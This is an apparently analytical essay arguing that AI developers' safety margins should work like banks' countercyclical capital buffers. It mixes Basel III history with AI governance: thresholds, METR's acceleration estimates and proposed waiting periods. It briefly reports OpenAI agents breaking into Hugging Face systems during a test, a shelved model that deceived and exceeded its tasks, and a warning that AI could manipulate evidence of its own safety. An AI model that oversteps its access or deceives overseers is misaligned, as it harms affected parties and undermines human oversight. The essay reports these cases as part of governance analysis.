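It is hard to tell how much of the delay and extra computing came from this caution and how much from an accident. Some weeks earlier, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a cybersecurity test, though Astra was not involved. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the response to both events. The company paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on the latest models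 it planned to release. It also held back its largest planned run, which it restarted on 28 August. The new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that Astra's release had slipped by "a certain number of weeks".

Much of this resulted from having too little margin before. OpenAI didn't learn of the Hugging Face break-in until a week after it happened. It then had to stop its research tasks and decide which ones could safely resume, case by case, and it admits to "great cost and delays to frontier research". If it had started isolating its test environments earlier, it could have spread the work over months, much as a bank builds up capital from its profits.

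A rival could gain from a delay like this. Days before OpenAI announced the training pause, Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were good enough that it didn't need to slow down. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) pointed out that the two companies might now release models at different times, just as both were preparing to go public. If effective compute grows 9x a year, a rival that keeps training gains about 9% in two weeks. The real gain was probably smaller, since OpenAI paused only part of its training. The late launch may have mattered more, because some customers who choose a rival's model in the meantime don't come back.

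### The model OpenAI didn't release

OpenAI gave up more the following month. It had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). On 28 September it confirmed that it would not release the model, whose behavior had failed to meet OpenAI's own standard. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, described high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond the assigned task without checking back.

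Gangwar (2026) writes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that GPT-6.1 Astra was expected to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help. By cancelling it, OpenAI lost the sales from an upgrade, at least until a successor passed the tests, and rivals had a chance to win customers who wanted agents that could work alone. The damage was limited because OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and GPT-6 Sol and Luna the week before the cancellation.

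OpenAI's decision to hold the model back is impressive, but it also had a commercial reason to do so, since businesses don't want an agent that lies to them and exceeds its instructions. The decision is therefore weaker evidence than it looks that firms will keep margins voluntarily. A harder test would be a model that served every paying customer well but could also help a few of them build a weapon.

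It is also unclear whether OpenAI gave up a major release to preserve a margin or only declined to sell a model that was already dangerous. It reported that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", but did not say where the bar was or how far it was from the point of danger.

### Whether developers should disclose their margins

If OpenAI had published its bar and the model's scores, outsiders could have settled that question. If developers published these for every model, outsiders could also see whether a developer's margin was shrinking. Cautious developers might benefit too, because customers and employees who care about safety could identify them.

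A disclosed margin could become a new minimum. Listed banks generally publish their target capital ratios, and investors expect them to keep to those targets. When supervisors lowered capital requirements during the pandemic, fewer than a fifth of the banks that Abad and García Pascual studied announced lower targets. The banks might have kept the same targets even if they hadn't published them, so this doesn't prove that publication was the reason. But a bank that has announced a 12% target can hardly fall to 10% without explaining why, even if its requirement is 9%.

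For AI this would mostly be a good thing, since the public has little to gain from a developer using up its margin. But if a voluntary margin becomes binding once it is public, a careful company will anticipate this and announce a smaller one or none. California's law strengthens this incentive, because it covers any margin in a developer's framework. Anthropic's public withdrawal of its 6x buffer is a discouraging precedent.

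Disclosure can also create pressure to reduce the margin. When shareholders see that a bank's capital is far above its target, they ask for dividends. If a developer announced that its new model was 7.5x from the danger point when the law required only 3x, its investors and product teams would ask why they had to wait for further safeguards. Even a pause made for good reasons can look like weakness, as the Axios headline shows.

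A worse drawback of secrecy is that a margin can disappear without outsiders noticing. The management buffers of British banks broadly shrank in the decade before the financial crisis, and outsiders couldn't calculate them because each bank's requirement was confidential. Supervisors had the figures and the buffers still shrank, so telling a supervisor isn't enough if the supervisor has no reason or power to act.

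As a reasonable compromise, the developer would tell its supervisor before testing begins what margin it intends to keep and what its early-warning level is. After the launch, it would publish how much of the margin the model used, whether the model reached the early-warning level, and how the developer responded. Investors couldn't use the figures to hurry that launch, but the public would see a trend over several models. OpenAI's statements about Astra in August came fairly close to this, since they gave the threshold, the date and the work that had stopped. However, OpenAI confirmed the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra only after the Wall Street Journal had reported it.

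This compromise needs a supervisor to receive the target, and so far only the EU has anything similar. Elsewhere, developers should publish their margins in advance despite the drawbacks. Some would announce smaller margins than they keep, but outsiders can check even a modest public figure, and the developer would find it harder to abandon in the week before a launch.

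## Countercyclical requirements in banking and their record

British banks let their management buffers shrink in the decade before the financial crisis, when they should have been building them up. Capital requirements can also shrink without any rule change, because they depend on how risky a bank's loans appear, and loans look safest late in a boom, when danger is building. A rule that loosens in good times and tightens in bad ones is procyclical, because it amplifies the economy's swings. Basel III's countercyclical buffer is meant to do the opposite.

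### How a fixed ratio loosens in a boom

Suppose a bank must hold capital equal to 9% of its risk-weighted assets, and it lends 100 to a building firm. In a boom, few builders default and the land they pledge as security is worth a lot, so the bank's model gives the loan a risk weight of 60% and the bank needs 5.4 of capital for it. In a recession, builders begin to default, the risk weight rises to 90%, and the bank needs 8.1 for the same loan.

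The required ratio is 9% in both the boom and the recession. In the boom, a bank with 54 of capital can make ten of these loans. In the recession, the same ten loans require 81 of capital, but by then the bank has lost 5.4 and has only 48.6 left, enough for six loans. It has to raise 32.4 from nervous investors or cut its lending by 40%.

A management buffer would reduce the effect, and so would the regulatory buffers within the 9% if banks were less reluctant to use them. But in a crisis, as Behn and colleagues point out, companies also draw on credit lines that banks agreed to earlier, so risk-weighted assets grow just when banks want them to shrink. When many banks cut lending together, firms can't refinance their debts and have to sell assets cheaply, which causes more losses at every bank. No single bank takes those wider losses into account when it decides to cut lending.

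Accounting rules used to have a similar effect. Before the crisis, banks recorded loan losses only after they had occurred, and the Basel Committee describes the resulting provisions as "too little, too late". Newer standards require banks to set money aside earlier, for losses they expect, but this could force them to set aside a great deal at once when forecasts suddenly worsen. The Committee found little sign of that during the pandemic, although government support kept losses low and made any effect hard to see.

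### The credit-to-GDP gap

An authority needs some warning sign to raise a requirement before a crisis. The Basel Committee's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010) draws on a comparison of possible warning signs by researchers at the Bank for International Settlements. Most of the signs had a serious flaw. House and share prices rose above trend before crises but fell back so early that an authority following them would have released the buffer before the crisis started. Bank losses were low in both ordinary good years and dangerous booms, so an authority couldn't use them to tell the two apart. Credit spreads, the extra interest that companies pay compared with safe borrowers, gave good warning of the 2007 crisis, but in the United States they made the mild recession of 2001 look worse than the banking troubles around 1990.

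The best single signal was the credit-to-GDP gap. An authority calculates it in three steps:

1. It divides all credit to households and non-financial companies by GDP. Bonds and loans from lenders other than banks count too, because banks can suffer from excessive credit even if they didn't supply it.
2. It estimates the long-run trend of this ratio with a statistical filter, which draws a smooth line through the country's past figures and gives more weight to recent ones. The filter uses only data available at the time.
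3. It subtracts the trend from the ratio.

The result determines a suggested buffer, as a percentage of risk-weighted assets:

- If the gap is 2 percentage points or less, the buffer is 0.
- If the gap is between 2 and 10, the buffer is 2.5 × (gap − 2) / 8.
- If the gap is 10 or more, the buffer is 2.5%.

For example, if credit is 156% of GDP and the trend is 150%, the gap is 6 percentage points and the suggested buffer is 1.25%. If the gap widens to 8 points, the buffer rises to 1.875%. The Committee chose thresholds of 2 and 10 points because they gave reasonable warning of past banking crises.

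The authority has to calculate and publish the formula's figure, but it can give more weight to other evidence, such as house prices, as long as it explains its decision. The European Central Bank (2019) calls this "guided discretion".

### Notice, release and matching between countries

An authority announces an increase up to 12 months ahead, so that banks can build capital from profits instead of cutting lending. A cut takes effect at once. Under the guidance, the authority should also say how long it expects the lower rate to last. A bank may use the freed capital as it likes, including paying it out to shareholders, unless its supervisor considers this imprudent and stops it.

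A bank's countercyclical buffer depends on where its borrowers are. If Sweden sets a rate of 2%, a German bank has to apply 2% to its Swedish loans. The bank's overall rate is an average weighted by where it lends, so a bank with 70% of its lending to the private sector in a country with a 1% rate and 30% in a country with a 2% rate needs a buffer of 1.3%. The bank's home authority may demand more for the foreign loans but not less. Home authorities have to match another country's rate only up to 2.5%, although that country may set a higher rate for its own banks.

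Without the matching rule, foreign banks could take over the lending that domestic banks gave up. Borrowers would then be as indebted as before, and the authority would have put its own banks at a disadvantage. Competition between national regulators makes them fear this more. The rule seems to have some effect. Chen and Friedrich (2022), a study the Basel Committee cites, found that large Canadian banks slowed their lending in foreign countries that raised the buffer.

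### The releases of March 2020

When the pandemic arrived, only six of the Basel Committee's 27 member jurisdictions had a positive countercyclical buffer rate, and two more had announced one. Seven of these eight cut or cancelled it in early 2020. None of them was dealing with the end of a credit boom, which is what the buffer was designed for. The only two earlier releases had also followed political events.

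Many euro area countries had a countercyclical rate of 0%, and the authorities responsible for buffers released little capital. Behn and colleagues estimate the total at a little over €20 billion, including cuts to other buffers. The European Central Bank's bank supervisors freed another €120 billion by relaxing the requirements they set for individual banks.

The Basel Committee tried to measure how cuts in requirements affected lending, using half-yearly data from up to 162 banks in 23 countries. During the pandemic, a cut of one percentage point in requirements other than the countercyclical buffer was associated with about 1.6 to 3.4 percentage points more loan growth over the half-year than the same cut at other times. Cuts in the countercyclical buffer were weakly associated with lending, but the association disappeared once the analysis accounted for differences between banks. This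 is unsurprising because so few countries had a buffer to cut.

Other studies the Committee cites are a little more encouraging. Avezum and colleagues (2021) found that buffer releases in Europe supported credit, especially to households. Saporta (2021) found that banks with more exposure to the British release raised their capital ratios less than other banks did, which suggests they used some of the capital it freed. But Andreeva and colleagues (2020) found that only a few banks lowered their capital targets. The releases probably helped somewhat, but governments were guaranteeing loans at the same time, and the buffer has not been tested in the kind of crisis it was built for.

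### The British rates

Britain has changed its countercyclical buffer rate often enough to show how the buffer works in practice. The table lists the Bank of England's decisions since 2016.

| Decision | New rate (%) | Date it was due to take effect |
|---|---|---|
| March 2016 | 0.5 | March 2017 (cancelled) |
| July 2016 | 0 | At once |
| June 2017 | 0.5 | June 2018 |
| November 2017 | 1 | November 2018 |
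| December 2019 | 2 | December 2020 (cancelled) |
| March 2020 | 0 | At once |
| December 2021 | 1 | December 2022 |
| July 2022 | 2 | July 2023 |

The Bank of England twice announced an increase in the countercyclical buffer rate and cancelled it before it took effect, first after the referendum on leaving the EU and then at the start of the pandemic. When the pandemic began, banks had to meet a rate of only 1%, although the Bank had already decided that 2% was right. Giving banks a year's notice makes an increase easier for them, but the authority then has to act at least a year before the trouble starts to get the full benefit.

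The UK's countercyclical capital buffer rate has stayed at 2% since July 2023. The Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2025) explains that the rate was left there in December 2025 because global risks were high, but British households and companies had little debt by past standards. The Bank kept the rate at 2% again on 26 November 2026 to leave banks room to absorb unexpected shocks, according to the Chinese financial news outlet Yicai's *英国央行：将逆周期缓冲资本率维持在2%不变* (2026).

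A rate of 2% would have been much too low in 2007. The Basel Committee's *Range of practices in implementing a positive neutral countercyclical capital buffer* (2024) cites the Bank's estimate that British banks would then have needed a countercyclical buffer of 3.5 to 5% to absorb their losses without severely restricting lending.

### The Spanish experiments

The best evidence on what such a buffer does in a credit bust comes from Spain, which introduced an early version, called dynamic provisioning, in 2000. It required banks to set aside part of their profits against loan losses even when no particular loan was in trouble.

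As a simplified example, suppose a bank has 1,000 in loans and loses an average of 10 a year over the whole cycle. In a good year it loses only 3, but it has to deduct 10 from its profits, and the other 7 goes into a reserve. After four good years the reserve holds 28. If the bank then loses 25 in a bad year, it again deducts 10 from its profits and takes the remaining 15 from the reserve, so its capital doesn't have to absorb the whole loss.

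Jiménez, Ongena and colleagues (2017), in *Macroprudential policy, countercyclical bank capital buffers, and credit supply*, treated several changes to Spain's rules as experiments, because each change affected some banks more than others. Their data, described in an earlier version of the study, *Macroprudential policy countercyclical bank capital buffers and credit*, cover banks, firms, individual loans and loan applications, so they could see how lending changed at the banks that had to set aside more. The financial crisis provided another experiment, because banks entered it with reserves of different sizes.

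Jiménez and colleagues found that during the crisis, an extra percentage point of buffer increased credit to firms by 9 percentage points, the firms' employment by 6 points and their chance of survival by 1 point. The effects on jobs and survival suggest that firms whose banks had thin buffers couldn't simply borrow elsewhere.

These results don't show that the reserves protected Spain as a whole. A comparison between banks can't measure how much total lending would have fallen without the rules. The reserves were far too small for the collapse of Spain's property market, and the country needed European money to rescue its banks in 2012. Some lending also shifted to banks that the rules didn't cover or affected less, a problem the Basel matching rule is meant to solve.

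Even so, the Spanish evidence is stronger than the evidence from the pandemic. Spanish banks had built their reserves before a credit boom collapsed, and the researchers could follow the same kinds of borrowers through the boom and the bust.

### When the gap gives the wrong signal

The credit-to-GDP gap can be badly wrong when an authority has to use it. Suppose a country has credit of 150, GDP of 100 and a trend ratio of 146%, so the gap is 4 percentage points and the formula gives a buffer of about 0.6%. If a recession then cuts GDP by 5% while credit stays the same, the ratio rises to 158% and the trend barely moves. The gap jumps to about 12 points, so the formula gives the maximum buffer during a recession.

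The formula can also miss a new boom that follows an old one. Suppose a long boom raises the trend to 175% of GDP, and credit then falls back to 160%. The gap is now −15 percentage points. If the trend stays where it is, credit can grow by another 17% of GDP before the formula suggests any buffer.

Wezel (2019), in *Conceptual Issues in Calibrating the Basel III Countercyclical Capital Buffer*, also found that in a sample of EU countries the gap was not always the best guide to banks' loan losses, which the buffer is meant to cover.

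*The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers* accepts that many criticisms of the gap have merit but argues that others mistake its purpose. It describes the gap as a starting point for deciding when to build a buffer, and argues that across many countries and crises the gap has been a robust single indicator of growing financial vulnerability. The Basel Committee's guidance warns against following the gap when it rises only because GDP has fallen, and suggests using market signals and banks' results to decide when to release the buffer.

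This is a good answer to the recession example, since no sensible authority would raise the buffer then. It is less convincing for the second boom, because an authority could defensibly cite the negative gap as a reason to do nothing. In a 2019 survey, however, about half of the jurisdictions told the Basel Committee that they used a wider range of indicators and relied on expert judgement. Greater reliance on judgement makes the decision depend more on whether the people making it are willing to raise the buffer.

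### Reluctance to tighten in good times

An authority that raises the buffer in a boom imposes a visible cost to prevent a crisis that may never come. If it succeeds, nobody can prove that the increase was necessary. In one economic model that the Basel Committee cites, the best policy cuts the chance of a bank run from 0.9% to 0.4% a quarter. It raises average output by only 0.1% but lowers output by 0.6% in normal times, so in most years the public sees only the cost.

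Some officials think their colleagues have given in to this pressure. GlobalCapital's *ECB bemoans states' missing capital buffers* reports that a member of the European Central Bank's supervisory board criticised governments for failing to introduce the buffer while the economy was doing well. At a conference covered in Eurofi's *Macroprudential framework review* (2026), an official said the underlying risks didn't justify all the differences in when countries had activated the buffer and how high they had set it.

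The low number of countercyclical buffers activated before 2020 is weaker evidence of regulators' reluctance than it seems. Countries that hadn't activated one told the Basel Committee that credit growth didn't justify it or that they preferred other tools. Many were still recovering from the financial crisis, so they may have been right. Because no credit bust followed, it is hard to tell whether regulators had good reason to wait or were just reluctant to act.

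Authorities have since been much more willing to raise their buffer rates. Five of the seven jurisdictions that cut theirs in 2020 had raised or reactivated them by 2022. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors risks to the EU's financial system, reports that every country that changed its rate in the year to March 2026 raised it. Croatia, for example, announced a rate of 2% from January 2027 because credit and other risks were growing. In June 2026 the Czech central bank also raised its rate, citing strong lending, rising debt and higher house prices, as dpa-AFX reported in *Czech Central Bank Raises Countercyclical Capital Buffer Rate* (2026).

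Raising capital requirements also seems to do less economic harm when banks are profitable. The European Central Bank (2025) found no sign that the requirements were restricting credit in the euro area, where banks held much more capital than required.

An authority can still loosen requirements in less visible ways. The Bank of England lowered its estimate of how much capital British banks needed overall while keeping its countercyclical rate at 2%. City AM's *Bank of England warns of rising global threat* pointed out that the Bank did this while warning that risks to financial stability had increased during 2025. There may be good reasons for such a change, but the countercyclical rate alone doesn't show whether an authority is becoming stricter.

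### A positive rate in ordinary conditions

Many authorities now avoid part of the problem by keeping a positive neutral rate, a buffer set above zero even when risks are neither low nor high. An authority with a neutral rate of 1% has a buffer to release even if it doesn't spot a boom in time. It can also release it in a pandemic or a political shock, which no measure of credit would have predicted. Luis de Guindos described this as a lesson of the pandemic in *Macroprudential policy and research*, a 2023 speech he gave as vice-president of the European Central Bank.

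The Basel Committee reported in November 2024 that at least 17 jurisdictions had adopted such a rate or were introducing one. Their targets ranged from 0.5% in Greece to 2% in Britain, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden. The Dutch central bank based its target on the roughly €12 billion that Dutch banks lost in the years around the financial crisis. It also wanted a rate high enough to release in stages, so that some would be left if a crisis got worse.

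By 31 March 2026 the ESRB counted 17 countries with this approach in the European Economic Area (the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein). The Committee's 2024 list also included Australia, Britain, Hong Kong and South Africa. The Philippines joined them in May 2026 with the Bangko Sentral ng Pilipinas' *Circular No. 1235* (2026). That makes at least 22, provided South Africa went ahead as planned. The increase from 17 is partly due to how countries are counted, since the ESRB includes Denmark and Norway, which activate the buffer early but have no formal neutral rate.

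By March 2026, 25 European countries had a positive countercyclical buffer rate in effect or had announced one, whether or not they called it neutral. In the euro area, the capital that banks hold for the buffer grew by €82.4 billion between the third quarters of 2022 and 2025, about four times what authorities there released in 2020.

Critics can fairly object that a buffer which is always on is hardly countercyclical. It also has a cost in every ordinary year, even when no crisis follows. Authorities with a neutral rate reply that they will still lower it in a crisis, when a release does most good, and can raise it in a boom. Banks also seem more willing to use capital that an authority has explicitly released than to draw on their other buffers.

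A positive neutral rate doesn't necessarily make banks safer overall, though. Britain and the Netherlands partly offset theirs by reducing other requirements, while Australia and Sweden did not. The Philippines is lowering its minimum CET1 ratio in stages as it introduces the new buffer. Across the European Economic Area, the ESRB finds that countercyclical buffers have grown since the pandemic by about as much as a separate set of buffers for systemic risks has declined. Authorities can now release more of the capital banks must hold, but the total has changed much less.

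Most European countries expect their buffer rate at the height of a boom to be the same under the new approach as before, according to A&O Shearman's *EU joint report on use of countercyclical capital buffer* (2025), a law firm's summary of work by the European Central Bank and the ESRB. They will reach that rate from a higher starting point, which gives them more time but no extra protection against a severe crisis.

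The extra protection may be necessary. The Basel Committee used the losses of large banks between 1990 and 2019 to simulate how much capital banking systems need above the minimum. The simulated systems needed 4.7% of risk-weighted assets on average over the cycle, and 7.2% in years of high crisis risk, to cover all but the worst 3% of outcomes. The 2.5-point difference matches the maximum buffer under the Basel formula. Covering all but the worst 1% required 9.1% on average and 12.9% in risky years, a difference of 3.8 points. These estimates assume that future losses will resemble past ones, and most of the large losses in the data come from a single crisis. An authority that can't be sure when risk is high might reasonably vary the requirement less and keep more capital in place all the time.

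## When an AI safety margin should rise or fall

An authority releases a bank's countercyclical buffer in a crisis because the public needs the bank to keep lending. For an AI developer, stress comes from the race with its rivals. When they are close, the developer has reasons to train faster, cut its tests short and trust its safeguards sooner, all of which make an accident more likely. The race therefore resembles the credit boom more than the crisis that follows, and the safety margin should grow while the race lasts. The sizing rule leads to the same conclusion, since the margin in the earlier example rises from about 7.5x to nearly 19x when the pace of progress doubles.

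The comparison with a boom is imperfect because a wider AI safety margin takes time as well as money. Banks can build capital from the high profits they earn in a boom. AI developers can also raise plenty of money during a race. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion. Money buys testers, monitoring and security, but time is the resource a developer in a race can least spare. An authority that raises the margin should therefore expect even more resistance than a central bank meets in a boom. It would also have to raise the margin for every developer at once, for the same reason that the Basel rules make countries match one another's buffers.

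### What could justify a smaller margin

A developer might ask for a smaller margin because it has proved that its safeguards work, because competition has slowed, or because the public urgently needs a model for defence.

If outside experts attack a misuse filter for six months and fail to defeat it, the developer can justify a higher danger point, which raises the limit on its models without cutting the margin. Cutting the margin as well would count the same evidence twice. That evidence may also be weaker than it looks, because the experts tested the filter on today's model and a more capable successor may need a stronger one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) also warns that once AI does much of a company's research, it may produce much of the evidence about its own safety and could manipulate it. An authority should therefore accept a higher danger point only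 for the kind of attack the experts tried and the model they tried it on.

A slower race is a better reason to lower the margin, because the sizing rule includes growth. If effective compute grew 4x a year instead of 9x, the 7.5x margin in the example could fall to a little over 5x. But growth can pause between large training runs and then resume, and a company can release fewer models while it keeps improving the ones it uses internally. A wide margin is also easier to keep in a quiet period, since a company gives up less by waiting when no rival is about to overtake it. An authority could wait until growth had stayed low for three generations of models, then lower only the part of the margin that covers growth and keep the allowances for missed abilities and later discoveries.

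An urgent need for defence is the closest parallel to a banking crisis. If criminals were exploiting a flaw in hospital software, a model too dangerous for general release might find and fix related flaws within days. But a model that can find such flaws can usually exploit them too, and a government that fears a rival state could call every new model defensive. A public authority, not the developer, should therefore decide whether to release the model. It should limit the release to named defenders and a named task, and set an end date. Such an emergency could justify wider access to an existing model, but not faster training of the next one.

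### Choosing a trigger

To raise the margin in time, an authority needs a sign that the race is speeding up. The table compares six candidates.

| Trigger | Reliability | Speed | Cost of an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Easy to measure, but misses better algorithms | Known before training starts | A miss leaves the margin too thin for a fast-improving model |
| Capability scores | Closest to the danger, but tests miss abilities | Known after training | A miss can put a dangerous model on the market |
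| Elapsed time | Certain, but unrelated to the pace of progress | Known in advance | Needless work in slow years, too little in fast ones |
| Rate of progress | Measures what uses up the margin, but estimates vary widely | Needs several models | A false alarm delays everyone, and a miss thins every margin at once |
| Release frequency | Public, but leaves out internal models | Known at once | Small, if it only prompts questions |
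| Time spent on testing | Shows pressure directly, but better tools also reduce it | Known before launch | A false alarm penalises efficient testers |

A regulator who relies only on a compute trigger can miss a speedup in AI progress. METR estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), its researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change.

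Release frequency is also a poor guide to changes in the pace of AI progress. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that anyone who looked only at public models could argue that the pace had stayed the same apart from one jump. The acceleration became clear only when METR included internal models. Still, release dates are easy to collect, and a burst of launches gives a supervisor good reason to ask questions.

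A drop in testing time is the most direct sign of competitive stress, much as looser lending standards are in a boom. If a company tested one model for ten weeks and a more capable successor for four, its supervisor should ask why. The company may have better tools, so someone has to judge whether competition explains the drop.

Elapsed time is a crude measure, but it is hard to dispute. A full reassessment scheduled every three months would still happen if every other measure failed. However, models improve much more in three months when progress is fast.

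The rate of AI progress is the best basis for deciding how wide a safety margin should be, because capability growth uses up the margin. Capability scores measure what a model can do now, not how soon a stronger one will follow, so they are better for judging how much of its margin a model has used. Anthropic already has a trigger based on the rate of progress, and the trigger's history shows how hard that rate is to measure.

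### Anthropic's automated-R&D threshold

In October 2024, Anthropic added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Such AI is dangerous because it could make every other dangerous ability arrive sooner. In March 2025, Anthropic split the threshold into two levels, one for AI that can fully automate entry-level research and one for AI that dramatically accelerates progress.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (April 2026) gave two ways to meet a single threshold. Either the models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or progress had dramatically accelerated. Acceleration counted as dramatic if Anthropic observed or expected progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. It also had to be plausible that automation was a substantial cause, so that the trend "could lead" to more acceleration.

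In July Anthropic made this criterion harder to meet. Progress must now also be twice the fastest sustained rate the company saw before AI contributed much, measured over at least three model generations. Further acceleration must now be likely rather than just possible.

Suppose progress would have slowed from 9x a year to 3x without AI, and AI keeps it at 9x. AI has then doubled the rate, because 9x growth is 3x growth twice over. This meets the April test of speed but fails the July test, because the pace never rose above 9x. Anthropic explained that the trend might well continue without accelerating in such a case. The change from the April test to the July test is sensible for a safety margin, because actual growth uses up the margin. But it also removes an early warning, because a company that gets half its pace from AI may be close to a real acceleration.

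In its public August risk report, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

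METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models it had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. At the start of November, Anthropic wrote in a filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models.

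If METR's suspicion is right, the declaration came nearly four months late. At double the usual pace, effective compute would have grown about fourfold in that time, enough to use up most of a 6x margin. But the word "expect" in the policy helped, because it let Anthropic act on a forecast without waiting for proof.

### How much faster progress had become

METR had unusually good access to Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks and held about 15 interviews. They took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models.

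METR relied partly on an Anthropic index that combines results from many benchmarks. Scores on the index had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), though other reasonable analyses gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

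Outsiders can't check much of this. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. The public figures are therefore only part of METR's case for a doubling.

The policy doesn't say how sure Anthropic must be that the rate has doubled, which matters when the estimate is 1.9 and its interval includes 2. The index would not be enough if Anthropic had to be confident of a doubling, but it would be more than enough if Anthropic only had to be unable to rule one out. Anthropic used the second, more cautious standard for biological weapons when it released Claude Opus 4, and if it had done the same here, it would probably have raised the alarm earlier.

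Researchers' productivity might give an earlier warning than a benchmark index. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why productivity has to rise much more than the pace of progress. Anthropic's baseline is 9x progress a year, with training compute and algorithms contributing 3x each. If AI improves only the algorithms, doubling the overall pace to 81x a year requires them to improve 27x a year, three times as fast as in the baseline. Researchers also need compute for experiments. If that matters as much as their labour, their labour has to speed up by three squared, or 9 times. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra puts the range at 4 to 9 times. Because new ideas get harder to find, the speed-up needed by now may be about 10 times. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times.

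A supervisor who tracked productivity could therefore have seen a large change before progress doubled. In July Kwa (2026) estimated that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, based on Anthropic's contributors merging eight times as much code a day in the second quarter as in 2021–24. But this assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Staff surveys are no more reliable. In May METR (2026) criticised the survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample and its framing, and pointed to earlier research showing how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. A change in these measures is enough reason to start an inquiry, but they are too unreliable to be used to set a margin.

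### What followed from the crossing

Anthropic didn't have to stop anything when it declared that it had met the threshold. Its policy lists what it plans to do at this point, whatever its competitors do:

- carry out ambitious research projects on protection against the best-resourced attackers;
- keep central logs of all critical AI development, and use AI to search them for security problems and suspicious behaviour;
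- assess its models' alignment systematically;
- build an internal team that finds more jailbreaks than the outsiders in its bug bounty programme;
- publish risk reports on this work, which at least one outside expert reviews.

GovAI describes the unilateral commitment here as a promise to pursue the relevant goals in Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, and Anthropic says these goals "are not hard commitments". The outside review is firmer, because Anthropic must complete one whenever a risk report covers a model past this threshold and the public version omits information a reader would need to judge the risk.

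Anthropic's policy requires a delay in only two situations. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until it matches their safety. Neither requirement applies in a close race against less careful developers, although Anthropic says it would still strongly consider a pause.

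These commitments are procyclical because they require a developer to wait when it has a comfortable lead but lapse when a rival catches up, which is when the margin should grow. Anthropic's reason is that if one careful company paused, the least careful ones could end up in front. This is a serious argument against one company raising its margin alone, but it doesn't justify a smaller margin for the industry. Anthropic thinks the best solution is for third parties to judge the safety arguments of all frontier developers.

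### Automatic rules and discretion

Anthropic wrote its threshold, reworded it twice in 2026, chose the evidence and decided when the company had crossed it. It also let METR inspect that evidence and publish its disagreement, so there is little sign of bad faith. But a company competing with other AI developers shouldn't have to decide alone whether AI development has become too fast.

An automatic rule would move that decision to a calmer time. For example, every developer's margin could rise when the confidence interval of a quarterly estimate includes a doubled rate. The regulator would also have to fix the method of analysis, since METR's data could give 1.1 or 2.9 depending on the method. But a fixed method goes out of date as models reach the top scores on old benchmarks, and a developer may learn to improve the index without changing much else.

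Bank authorities deal with a similar problem through guided discretion, in which a formula suggests a buffer and the authority explains any departure from it. An AI authority could do the same, but raise the margin above the formula's figure whenever it saw a reason and set a lower one only after an outside review. This would produce more false alarms than a bank authority would accept. Each would delay progress by some months, but a missed danger could do permanent harm.

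An AI authority should also apply increases in the margin at once and announce cuts in advance, so that outsiders have time to object. Under Basel, banks get up to a year's notice of an increase, while a cut takes effect at once. A year's notice would be useless in AI, because at 9x growth a model could use up a whole 6x margin before the increase applied.

### The proposed waiting period

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a simple automatic rule under which a company would wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it to help build the next. The rule is a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and is part of legislation he outlined on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor. His earlier *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published in September,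 argued that developers should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risk has time to keep up.

Anthropic will try a shorter version itself. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, reports that Anthropic is also delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Its share price rose about 8% in early trading on the news, so investors don't seem to have feared that it would fall far behind its competitors.

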